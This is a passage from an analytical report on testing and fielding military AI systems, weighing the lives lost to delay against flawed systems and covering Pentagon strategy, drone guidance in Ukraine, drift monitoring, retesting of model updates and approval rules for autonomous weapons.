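An army can also field a system in some places while it continues testing for others. Suppose three quarters of the drone deaths occur at front-line bases where no transport aircraft land. If the army fields the system there immediately, waiting at the other bases leads to 1 death a month, instead of the 4 a month from waiting everywhere. The three-month test still saves 12.6 lives, but only 3 people die during the wait, a net saving of 9.6 lives. It is now better than the one-month test, which saves 9 lives with 1 death during the wait, a net saving of 8.

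Limited fielding helps in this case because the bases that most need the system are not the ones where a flaw would do the most harm. If the army instead chose a quarter of its bases at random, it would get a quarter of the benefit and a quarter of the risk.

A flaw does less harm if the army can switch the system off after fielding it. Suppose engineers check the system's records every day and have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that it tracks transport aircraft as targets before it fires at one. If they then switch it off, the average loss from the flaw falls from 90 lives to 18. A one-month test would save 0.2 × 0.5 × 18, or 1.8 lives, but lose 4, so the army should field the system immediately.

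That conclusion depends on the 80 per cent figure, which also needs evidence. The army also has to be able to go back to its old guns. If it has scrapped them, or its crews have forgotten how to use them, switching off the new system leaves the bases undefended.

### Which of the numbers are guesses?

Testers can calculate the chance of finding a flaw if they know how often it appears. A flaw that appears in 2 per cent of trials has a 70 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 59 independent trials. But if the flaw affects only transport aircraft and no trial includes one, the chance is zero.

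Officials can estimate the chance of a serious flaw from the record of similar systems, though new AI often has few close precedents. A small error in this estimate can change whether waiting saves more lives than it loses. In the three-month example, if the chance is 19 per cent rather than 20, waiting saves 11.97 lives, fewer than the 12 it loses.

An army at war can count its dead, but officials can't know how many of those people a system would have saved until someone has tested it. If the developer claims that the system stops 80 per cent of drones and it really stops 20 per cent, waiting a month would lead to 1 preventable death instead of 4. An official who uses the developer's claim to justify skipping the test is relying on the claim that the test was supposed to check.

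When the inputs are this uncertain, the break-even point is often more useful than the result. The three-month test saves lives on balance if waiting leads to fewer than 4.2 deaths a month. Officials who are confident that the true figure is near 1, or near 20, can decide without knowing it exactly.

### Field to learn

The National Academies committee recommended that the Air Force "field to learn". A certified AI test team would rigorously test a system on the "back bench" before users received it. Developers would then use feedback from users to improve the system, and each update would be tested too. The committee acknowledged that speed and thorough testing conflict. It preferred to err towards caution, but not lethargy, until testers and users had more experience with AI.

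This is how the committee applied the precautionary principle. CNAS (2024), the American think tank where Wallin works, advised all states developing military AI to take a similar approach until they have more experience testing and fielding it.

The principle is hard to apply when waiting is dangerous too. Suppose officials think the chance of a serious flaw is between 10 and 40 per cent, and that waiting leads to between 2 and 10 deaths a month. If they cautiously assume a 40 per cent chance of a flaw, the three-month test saves 25.2 lives. But if they also cautiously assume 10 deaths a month from waiting, the delay leads to 30 deaths. Officials can't decide whether to run the test by caution alone, since they could be cautious about either danger.

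Armies can partly avoid the problem by testing faster. The committee described a developer on Project Maven whose test system cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours. If the army in the example could do its three-month test in a week, the delay would lead to about one death instead of 12. But the Maven tools measured only the accuracy of models in isolation, and flights with real crews are harder to speed up.

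In the summary of its report, a National Academies committee warned that the risks of staying "frozen in place" on AI testing would grow. The committee argued that rigorous testing would increase the Air Force's ability to field AI. The Defense Science Board wanted testing to extend into training and operations, because forces learn much about a system only after its formal tests end.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

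Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put more weight on speed. In the Department of War's AI strategy, signed on 9 January 2026, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI's behaviour matches what people intend. He told officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". The US Navy's AI strategy repeats his ranking of the two risks, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

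Hegseth also wanted the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That would rule out a three-month test before fielding, though not a test of a few weeks. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The board can't waive the operational test that Congress requires before a major weapon goes into full production, but it could presumably waive departmental rules such as DoD Manual 5000.101.

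In the strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list of things that includes data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean removing whatever slows testing, such as a shortage of ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he considered testing itself an obstacle.

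The best argument for his approach is that peacetime officials often underestimate the harm caused by delay. Investigators can find out who approved a system that kills the wrong people, but when soldiers die because a useful system is still in testing, people may never connect the deaths with the delay.

Hegseth later tried to make the harm caused by waiting more visible. He instructed officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a Pentagon task force, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. These records could eventually replace some guesses about that harm, if someone also works out what the equipment would have prevented. To compare it with the harm done by equipment fielded too early, the Pentagon would need equally good records of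 the latter.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by how fast the military adopts technology, not by reliability or performance. This is partly right, since Hegseth demanded monthly figures on the speed of deployment and set no measure of reliability. But he also ordered measures of "mission impact", which could reveal an unreliable system if the people collecting them look for failures.

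A more basic problem is that Hegseth ranked the two risks the same way for every system. His ranking is plausible for a tool that formats reports, because its errors usually do little harm and its users can easily go back to their old method. For the air-defence system in the example, the right choice depended on the number of drone deaths, the location of the bases and the chance of noticing a flaw in time. The strategy contains no figures to show that waiting is always the greater risk.

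### Competitions as tests

In September 2026, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. According to MeriTalk, its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that the military would decide which systems to expand and which to cut based on competitions, exercises and performance in combat. They promised that nobody would declare the new systems "ready on paper", but their letter didn't specify when operational testing would begin. The project has about a year to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

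Competitions are useful tests because rival systems face the same conditions, soldiers can operate them, and a poor design can fail in public before the Pentagon has spent much on it. But the winner's score is usually higher than its true reliability. Suppose ten companies each enter a drone that has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding on any attempt, and each drone makes ten attempts. The chance that at least one drone succeeds all ten times is 68 per cent. A buyer who sees only the winner's record may think that drone is close to perfect, though it is no more reliable than the other nine.

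The remedy is to give the winner a fresh set of trials and ignore its competition score. In 59 new attempts, a drone with a reliability of 0.8 would almost certainly fail several times. The new trials also need to include the conditions of the theatre where the drone will be used. West and Strasiser want commanders in the Pacific and Europe to choose different mixes of systems, so a drone that wins in one theatre may still need testing for the other.

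### Does testing delay programmes?

Trials in 2025 showed that some autonomous systems the US military was trying to field quickly still had serious faults. Reuters reported in August that year that during a Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. In a separate test, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error.

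The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using software from Anduril, an American defence company, had stopped responding to commands in another Navy exercise. It also reported that a trial of Anduril's counter-drone interceptor had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril responded that failures are a normal part of developing weapons quickly.

It is better to find faults in trials than in battle, and a developer whose trials never fail may be choosing easy ones. But trials can also endanger people, as the capsized boat shows, so developers need to check the most dangerous functions before sailors work beside the system. The reports don't show how often autonomous systems fail in general, because journalists are more likely to hear about a crash than about an uneventful test.

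Faults like these may cause much of the delay that people blame on testing. In 2011, the Pentagon's operational test office reviewed 67 major programmes that had fallen behind schedule. Testing had revealed performance problems in 56 of them, while problems conducting the tests had contributed to the delay in only eight. Without the tests, troops would have received equipment that still had those faults.

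The test office had an interest in defending its work, but the Government Accountability Office reached a similar conclusion in 2015. It found that the test office's oversight had led to few significant disputes and only limited increases in cost and time. Neither review shows that every test was worth the delay it caused, and both mostly concerned conventional equipment.

Two other causes of delay are unrelated to faults in the AI, and a military could fix both without giving up any test evidence. One speaker told the National Academies committee that developers had planned to test an AI function rapidly but were held up by a delay in flight-testing the aircraft that carried it. The committee's report recommends testing as much of the AI as possible before installing it. The committee also found that Eglin Air Force Base, a major test site, charges its customers for tests, which makes it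 difficult to fund urgent ones immediately.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, delays in fielding weapons do serious harm, and many of the weapons are cheap. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot during the final approach. With some AI-guided drones, the pilot selects a target through the camera and the software flies the rest of the way.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. It also says this makes success three to four times more likely, but those ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. Some of the successes are imprecise, because Ukrainian forces may accept a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

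Only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine contracted in 2024 were AI-guided. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, reported that the technology spread from short-range drones in 2025 to longer-range fixed-wing ones in 2026.

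Ukrainian developers also update their models frequently. Russian forces change their camouflage and decoys, so target-recognition models constantly need new data from the front. In *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, Bondar told Euromaidan Press that developers had moved from one huge platform towards small models, which are cheaper and easier to train and update. The government created a single military dataset with standard labels. When models change this quickly, the version tested might no longer be in use by the end of a three-month test. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned American testers to expect updates in "hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

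A simple calculation shows why Ukraine could reasonably field such guidance with little testing. Suppose a force launches 1,000 drones a month. At the middle of CSIS's ranges, 150 would hit without AI guidance and 750 with it. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that the guidance has a flaw that makes every drone miss for a month before it is fixed. A one-month test that always found the flaw would save an average of 30 hits (0.2 × 150), but the delay would lose an average of 480 (0.8 × 600).

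Even if CSIS's figures are wrong, fielding the AI-guided drones immediately is better unless fewer than about 19 per cent of them hit their targets. If 25 per cent did, the delay would mean 80 fewer hits.

Ukraine's experience supports quickly fielding drone guidance for the final approach, because the pilot still chooses the target and a failure usually wastes only a drone. It provides little evidence about how quickly an army should field weapons that select their own targets.

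### What combat can and cannot show

Combat shows how a weapon copes with a real enemy, and it can also reveal that a weapon clearly doesn't work. Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets, according to The Wall Street Journal.

Measuring how well a weapon works is harder, because the result of a strike may go unseen. Vovchuk, a representative of a company that had sold more than 15,000 units of targeting software, told The Christian Science Monitor that heavy jamming around valuable targets sometimes kept the company from confirming strikes visually. The company knew of three tanks that its systems had definitely destroyed and of many strikes on supply targets.

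Missing results are especially misleading when the conditions that prevent results from being recorded also cause failures. Suppose a force launches 600 drones under light jamming, where 80 per cent hit, and 400 under heavy jamming, where 40 per cent hit. The true success rate is 64 per cent. If the force learns the results of 90 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, it will see 464 hits in 620 known results, or 75 per cent. It would overestimate the success rate by 11 percentage points even if it reported every result it had.

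Published videos are even weaker evidence because armies choose which ones to release. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), footage of Russia's Lancet-3 drone suggested that it could hit some artillery and rocket launchers but didn't show it pursuing camouflaged targets. The drone may have been unable to find them, or Russia may not have released such footage. A video of a hit also rarely shows whether the software or the pilot guided the drone. Western experts questioned how much of the Lancet's flight was automated.

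Combat records may omit the most harmful errors. A unit that destroys a civilian truck may record a successful strike on a military one, so a recogniser that often confuses the two could appear to perform well. Testers on a range can catch this error because they know what every vehicle is.

Filming strikes from a second drone gives better evidence if the force chooses at random, before launch, which strikes to film. With 100 filmed strikes, it could estimate the success rate to within about 10 percentage points. The filming drones would also have to reach the heavily jammed areas, or the estimate would have the same bias as the original records.

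## When must a system be tested again after it is fielded?

Earlier test results can go out of date when developers retrain the AI model, engineers replace a sensor, or the enemy adopts new camouflage. A force that films a random sample of its strikes can estimate how well a weapon worked last month, but that estimate may not hold next month if any of these changes occur. May Casterline, a co-chair of the National Academies committee and a data scientist at NVIDIA, told Federal News Network that retraining should keep pace with changes on the ground, and that a serial test process with fixed milestones is too slow for this.

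### From the first images to the first update

Consider a radar recogniser that reports missile launchers. Over its life, testers examine more than the model:

| Stage | What testers check | A fault they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whether the images are genuine, correctly labelled and varied enough | No images show vehicles in snow |
| Model alone | How well it does on images it has not seen | It reports fuel trucks as launchers |
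| Model inside the system | Whether it works with the real radar and computer | The drone's computer runs it too slowly |
| System with its users | Whether a unit can do its mission with it | Analysts ignore correct alerts |
| Fielded system | Whether it still works as well as it did in trials | New netting hides launchers |
| Updated model | Whether the update fixed the fault without causing others | It finds launchers under netting but misses some in the open |

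At the first stage, the National Academies committee wants data to be sound, meaning that each sample is a legitimate example of what the system might receive, and complete, meaning that the samples cover all possible inputs. Testers can check soundness one image at a time, but they have no full list of possible inputs to check completeness against. Wrong labels also distort test scores. If 4 per cent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect recogniser will score only 96 per cent, and one that has learned the same labelling mistakes may score higher.

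When testers examine the model alone, its accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the model is shown 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, and it reports 150 launchers, of which 90 are real. Its recall, the share of real launchers that it finds, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 60 per cent. Its accuracy, the share of all vehicles that it classifies correctly, is 93 per cent, but a model that never reported a launcher would still have an accuracy of 90 per cent.

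A drone has little room or power for a large computer, so engineers may compress the model before installing it, for instance by storing its parameters less precisely. The Department of Defense therefore tells operational testers to consider the effects of compression. If the compressed model gives different answers from the original, the earlier test scores don't measure the performance of the model in the drone.

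### Four datasets, one of them secret

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 divides the data for building and testing a model into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Can developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | To adjust the model's parameters | Yes |
| Validation | To tune the training process | Yes |
| Test | To measure the finished model | Yes |
| Independent test | To measure the model in familiar and new operational conditions | No |

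The first three sets may all come from the same collection of images, so a good score on the third shows that the model works on other images like those it learned from. The independent test set can also include faulty inputs, such as a radar image with part of the data missing.

Even if the fourth set stays secret, reusing it to compare versions can make the best score misleading. Suppose developers submit 20 versions of a recogniser, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and testers score them all on the same 400 images. Chance typically moves each score by about 1.5 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of them will score about 93 per cent. That version would average 90 per cent on new images, but retesting it on the same images will give the same high score because it happens to suit them.

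Reusing a test set on successive versions of a model makes the results less reliable, though this effect is smaller when the versions share many errors, as they usually do. The results become unreliable much faster if testers tell developers which images the model got wrong, because developers can then train the next version on similar ones.

Testers can reuse a set of test images for longer if they tell developers only whether each version passed. Suppose an army requires a reliability of 0.95, allows up to 20 attempts, and passes a version only if it gets every image right. A version below that standard has at most a 0.25 per cent chance of getting 117 independent images right, so the chance that any of 20 such versions passes is at most 5 per cent. One set of 117 images is therefore enough for all 20 attempts, while a single attempt needs 59 images. This works only if developers learn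 nothing except that a version failed, and if testers retire the set once a version passes. The stricter test also rejects more good versions, and a recogniser with a reliability of 0.99 has a 31 per cent chance of passing it.

A test set also becomes outdated as armies change their vehicles and camouflage. Testers can give old images to the developers for training and replace them with new ones, but they then need a steady supply. An army that updates a model every week and tests each update on 59 new images needs 3,068 a year.

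### What should trigger another test?

The Department of Defense requires each programme to set criteria for further operational testing after a system enters service, and to plan how it will notice changes in the design or environment that might call for more tests. Its manual mentions new sensors, new data and changing threats, but leaves the thresholds to each programme. Officials should set those thresholds before fielding, because a unit that has come to depend on a system has a reason to explain away signs of failure.

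For the radar recogniser, the triggers might be:

| Trigger | Example | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Developers retrain it on winter images | The old and new versions on the same images |
| New sensor | A radar with finer resolution | The model on images from the new radar |
| New theatre | A move from the desert to Norway | The model on local images, then in live trials |
| New threat | The enemy starts using inflatable decoys | The model and its analysts against decoys |
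| Drift | Accuracy falls for no known reason | Recent images, to find the cause |

MIT Lincoln Laboratory had to retrain the US Air Force's Global Synthetic Weather Radar with new data for different parts of the world, the National Academies committee reported. The laboratory built the system to estimate what a radar would show in places that have none, using lightning data, satellite images and weather models.

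Officials usually know about a new model, sensor or theatre in advance, and intelligence staff may warn of a new threat. Drift is harder to notice. A computer can detect data drift, which is a change in the inputs, without having the right answers. For example, it might detect that radar images have become noisier or that the recogniser now reports twice as many launchers. But the noise may not affect accuracy, and the enemy may have brought more launchers. Accuracy can also fall without an obvious change in the inputs, such as when a new decoy looks almost exactly like a launcher. Testers need cases with known answers to measure accuracy.

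### How many known answers does it take to notice a fall?

Suppose the recogniser was right 90 per cent of the time in trials, and the army wants to know if its accuracy has fallen to 80 per cent. The army will accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real fall. The number of cases needed is about

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

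On the bell curve, 1.645 corresponds to the 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and 0.842 to the 80 per cent chance of detection. The first square root measures how much results vary by chance at the old accuracy, and the second does the same at the new one. An exact calculation, without the bell curve, gives 78 cases, with an alarm at 13 errors.

Smaller falls take many more cases to detect:

| Fall in accuracy | Cases with known answers |
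|---|---|
| From 90% to 85% | 253 |
| From 90% to 80% | 69 |
| From 90% to 70% | 20 |

Collecting 69 cases might take a few days on a test range, but in combat a unit may never learn what most of the vehicles were. If the recogniser examines 200 vehicles a day and the unit can confirm the identity of two, collecting 69 cases takes about five weeks. By then, a recogniser whose accuracy fell on the first day will have made about 690 extra errors. Checking more often catches some falls in accuracy sooner but also produces more false alarms. If an army runs a fresh test every month, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 per cent.

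Analysts could supply more answers by examining a random sample of images themselves, but they make mistakes too. Suppose they only say whether each vehicle is a launcher, and are wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the recogniser. A recogniser that is right 90 per cent of the time will then match their answers in 86 per cent of cases, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time will match them in 77 per cent. This narrows the gap from 10 percentage points to 9 and raises the number of cases needed from 69 to 106. If analysts and the recogniser mistake the same decoys for launchers, examining more cases will not reveal those errors.

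An army can also test the system on its own vehicles, because it knows where many of them are. Daily drone flights over them could quickly reveal damage to the drone's radar or the effect of bad weather. The army would still need confirmed cases from enemy territory to learn how the enemy's new netting affects the system.

When monitoring shows a fall in accuracy, going back to an earlier version of the model helps only if an update caused the fall. If the enemy has changed its camouflage, the earlier version will probably do no better. The unit then has to restrict the recogniser's use or have an analyst check more of its answers until developers can retrain it.

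### How much testing does an update need?

The National Academies committee expected the amount of testing to depend on how much each update changes, and expected later versions to usually need less testing than the first few. For mission- and safety-critical systems, especially those that can lead to lethal effects, it wanted a short operational test before the military fields any substantive update. Testers could run this "mini-OT" in a realistic simulation, and should include people who tested the original version.

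The committee's approach suits ordinary software, because engineers can often trace which parts of a program a change affects. If they change the colour of a map, they have little reason to retest the radio. A neural network has no such separate parts, and training it on 500 winter images adjusts parameters that it also uses in the desert, so a small change to the data can alter answers anywhere. Speakers told the National Academies committee that performance could change significantly with every update. That committee called for forces to repeat earlier tests whenever they retrain a model in the field, to check that nothing has broken. This is known as regression testing.

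An average score is a poor measure of what an update has changed. Suppose a new version raises accuracy on 10,000 stored images from 95 to 96 per cent. It may have corrected 150 errors and made 50 new ones, or corrected 450 and made 350 new ones. Users who have learned when to distrust the old version will meet many more surprises in the second case.

Testers can instead measure the scope of an update by counting how many answers it changes. The Department of Defense lists a related method, differential testing, in which testers compare the outputs of similar programs and treat disagreements as signs of a fault. The contractor that took over the synthetic weather radar similarly checked its own version against Lincoln Laboratory's prototype.

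For a recogniser, this comparison has the large advantage that testers don't need to know the right answers. An answer that stays the same is as right or wrong as before, so the new version's failure rate cannot exceed the old rate plus the share of answers that changed. Suppose earlier trials showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that the old version fails no more than 5 per cent of the time. If both versions then give the same answers on 299 randomly chosen field images, testers can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of answers have changed. The new version should therefore fail no more than 6 per cent of the time. Testers can be at least 90 per cent confident in that limit, since the two limits it combines each carry a 5 per cent risk of error.

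This supports the committee's expectation that later versions usually need less testing, provided that the old evidence still applies. If the enemy has changed its camouflage since the trials, the 5 per cent limit may no longer hold for either version. The changed answers may also fall mostly on one kind of vehicle. If 1 per cent of the vehicles are ambulances, an update that changes 1 per cent of answers could change the answer for every ambulance. Testers should therefore compare the versions separately for each kind of vehicle and each condition in which an error would do serious harm.

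Small losses in performance can also add up. If testers accept any update that is no more than one percentage point worse than the previous version, the tenth update could be ten points worse than the original. Testers can prevent this by comparing each update with the original as well as with the previous version.

The short operational test could show that the new model overloads the drone's computer or that analysts misunderstand its new alerts. But twenty flights without a failure support a reliability of only 0.86, so the test would miss most small losses of accuracy. A critical system needs both this test and the comparison on stored images, because each can find faults that the other misses.

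Developers can also limit what an update affects. In the recogniser's case, they could keep the old model for the desert and use the retrained one only in Norway, with a switch that reads the drone's position, like the lock described earlier. If testers show that the switch works, they don't have to repeat the desert trials, which they would have to do if the model changed everywhere. However, the army then has to maintain two models.

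Updates can make a model worse if the new data are bad. The committee warned that corrupted or deliberately poisoned field data could significantly reduce performance, especially if nobody notices the attack. A Pentagon test official suggested keeping some training data in reserve so that developers could rebuild a model after such an attack.

Urgent updates are the hardest to test properly, because developers make them when the system is already failing. The committee cited one possible model, the process Air Force units use to request emergency reprogramming of electronic warfare equipment. An army could decide in advance which tests it will never skip, such as the comparison on stored images, which takes a computer minutes or hours.

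### Project Maven

The Pentagon first dealt with repeated updates on a large scale in Project Maven. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up the project in April 2017, and its first staff had no experience of testing AI. According to the National Academies committee, they relied on help from outside organizations, including the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and military research laboratories. Companies supplied their own test results, but the team also tested every model on data the companies had never seen.

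The committee drew on Maven for its view that later versions of a system usually need less testing. One reason was that Maven's testers had gained experience. Many users had never worked with AI, so the team translated measures such as precision and recall into terms that mattered to them.

The test system that cut the evaluation of a Maven model from months to hours shortened only one stage of the process. If, for example, evaluation took 12 weeks and laboratory integration and live flights took another six, cutting evaluation to a few hours would reduce the total from 18 weeks to about six. The system also let developers quickly compare many versions on withheld data. This speeds up improvement but can make the test set less reliable sooner, unless testers limit the results they report or keep adding images.

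The outcome for users is harder to judge because Maven had no formal requirements for how well its models should perform, so acceptance rested mainly on the agreement with users described earlier. In January 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general found that Maven lacked a formal process for documenting its acquisition metrics and procedures, which could hold back its growth (Defense One, *Project Maven Shows Need for Better Acquisition Policies, DOD Watchdog Finds*, 2022). The finding concerned acquisition, not the accuracy of the models, but poor records also make retesting harder because testers cannot compare a new version with an old one without knowing how the old one was measured.

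Maven performed well below human analysts in Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, but the figures do not show whether updates had improved it. An outsider would need the scores of successive versions on the same images to judge that. Testers can learn more from Maven's much lower accuracy in bad weather, which shows that every new version needs its own trials in those conditions.

Retraining may also stop helping. The National Academies committee learned from Maven and other projects that when developers add AI to an older system, performance eventually reaches a plateau. To improve performance further, developers have to redesign the system around the AI and the people who use it, and testers then have to repeat most of the earlier stages.

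### What car companies have that armies lack

The driverless car developers described earlier monitor and retrain their models in much easier conditions than the Air Force faces. Their test fleets can produce petabytes of data a week (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which they can send to large computing centres. In 2023, the National Academies committee knew of no commercial product that could support this monitoring and retraining across the Air Force's scattered operations.

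One obstacle is bandwidth. Suppose a drone records 100 gigabytes of images on a flight, and its unit can spare a link of 2 megabits per second. Sending everything would take 4.6 days. Sending only the 1 per cent of images on which the recogniser and an analyst disagreed would take 67 minutes. Those images are useful for retraining, but they over-represent errors, so measuring accuracy requires a random sample. That sample can be small. Sending 69 images of one megabyte each would take less than five minutes. A slow link therefore hinders retraining much more than monitoring. If the enemy jams the link completely, the unit can do neither remotely.

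Data rights are another obstacle. A car company that builds its own model already has the training data and parameters, but an army that buys a model may receive neither. The Department of Defense tells testers to work with programme managers on contracts that provide access to the training data, the trained model and the training methods. Without the training data, testers cannot check that their test set is independent of it. Maven never fully resolved how its contracts should protect companies' intellectual property. Owners of the host equipment can also hinder updates. One speaker told the National Academies committee that a programme owner's restrictions had made it difficult to update an AI function on a hardware platform.

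Military aircraft also need recorders that save both the model's inputs and its outputs. If a drone keeps only its alerts, developers may learn that it missed a launcher but will not have the image they need to find out why. Adding recorders after an aircraft enters service can be expensive, so the committee wanted the Air Force to include them in the original requirements.

The National Academies committee found that operational units had no staff trained to monitor, retrain or recertify models, and no equipment for it. It suggested placing AI testers in some units, where they could work even when communications fail. This would speed up local fixes but also increase the number of versions in service. If ten units each retrain the same recogniser on their own images, the army has ten models to test, and a result from one unit may not apply to the others. Local testers could compare each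 new version with the common original before the unit uses it, then send the results and images to a central team once communications are restored.

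## Who decides that testing has been enough, and what happens in practice?

Testers in a unit can compare a retrained model with the original, but they rarely have the authority to decide whether it is good enough to use. In the United States, several officials and organisations have a part in that decision, but they differ in what they can block:

| Official or body | Role | What they can block |
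|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Plans the system's development and testing | The start of operational testing, if the system isn't ready |
| Service test agency | Runs the operational tests and reports the results | Nothing directly, but a bad report makes approval harder |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Approves test plans and reports independently on the results | A test with an inadequate plan, and full-rate production until the report is finished |
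| Senior reviewers of autonomous weapons | Approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding | Either step |
| Acquisition executive | Decides whether to produce and field the system | Production and fielding |
| Commander | Decides whether and how to use the system | Its use in the commander's own operations |

The director has the most power before a test. Under American law, the armed forces can't begin operational testing of a major programme until the director has approved the test plan in writing. After testing, they can't move to full-rate production until the Secretary of Defense and Congress have received the director's report. But the acquisition executive can still buy a weapon that the director has found ineffective.

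The law puts a programme under the director if its research and development costs more than $525 million in 2020 dollars, or if its procurement is expected to cost more than $3 billion, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025). The director can add other programmes. Cost is a poor guide to the harm an AI model could do, because a target recogniser may cost far less than either figure and still mark targets for a whole army.

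Several approvals also add little protection if they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose the trials of a recogniser left out snow, and each of three reviewers would have a 70 per cent chance of noticing this if they examined the trials. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss the gap is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If all three read only a summary that doesn't mention the weather, they will all miss it.

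The commander is the last person to decide whether a system has been tested enough, and usually has the least time to do so. A commander in Norway, for example, can refuse to use a recogniser tested only in deserts, but can rarely order new trials and may not know where the earlier ones took place. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times, in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), that human judgement over a military AI system requires a robust understanding of its operating boundaries, which comes from development, rigorous testing and training.

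Commanders may soon depend even more on earlier tests. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes current systems as ones where a human initiates actions. It envisions future systems where AI initiates them "with human monitoring". A commander who no longer approves each action has to judge in advance how the system will behave.

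### The review of autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets the strictest approval requirement, but only for some weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must also approve it before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the one for research and engineering.

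The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised defensive systems such as guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, but cannot waive the separate legal review.

The directive requires testing to show that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". It also requires weapons to be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but it sets no failure rate and no number of trials. Testing against adaptive adversaries is demanding, because testers have to look for weaknesses as an enemy would. Functioning "as anticipated" is a less demanding requirement. If developers expect a munition to miss 30 per cent of the time and it does, it has met that requirement, and officials still have to decide whether that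 rate is acceptable.

The directive treats similar software very differently depending on its place in an attack:

- A munition that finds and strikes its own targets needs the senior review.
- A drone that flies itself to a target chosen by its pilot is semi-autonomous. It has to meet the testing standard but doesn't need the review.
- A separate tool that suggests targets to an analyst is arguably not a weapon at all, although its errors could lead to the same mistaken strike.

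Definitions therefore help decide who examines the evidence. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) called for an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon does not appear to have revised the directive since January 2023, although Emil Michael agreed in May 2026 that it needed updating.

In June 2026, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. His order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, set a 120-day deadline for standard test methods. The deadline passed around the beginning of October, but the methods do not appear to be public. Standard methods would help officials compare results from different programmes, but officials would still need to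 decide which results are good enough.

### What auditors found in ten AI projects

*Artificial Intelligence*, a report the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including all its armed services, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

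The answers came from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*:

- Six officials said their offices had identified risks in using the project in operations, and four said they had not.
- Seven said someone would continuously monitor the project's outputs after deployment and, as mentioned earlier, three didn't know.
- Nine components had set up bodies to oversee AI, or had begun to.
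- Seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.

Four officials also reported that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's six responsible-AI tenets, which cover topics such as oversight, verification and monitoring. EconoTimes made the stronger claim that none of the requirements in these four cases matched the tenets. If so, a project could pass a test of every formal requirement without anyone checking it against a single tenet.

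The tenets can't block a project by themselves. They come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the memo was "not a department instruction".

The six projects with identified risks are not necessarily the worst, because a team that knows, for example, that its recogniser confuses trucks with launchers can test for that error. The four teams that identified no risks may have had harmless or early-stage projects, or they may not have looked hard enough.

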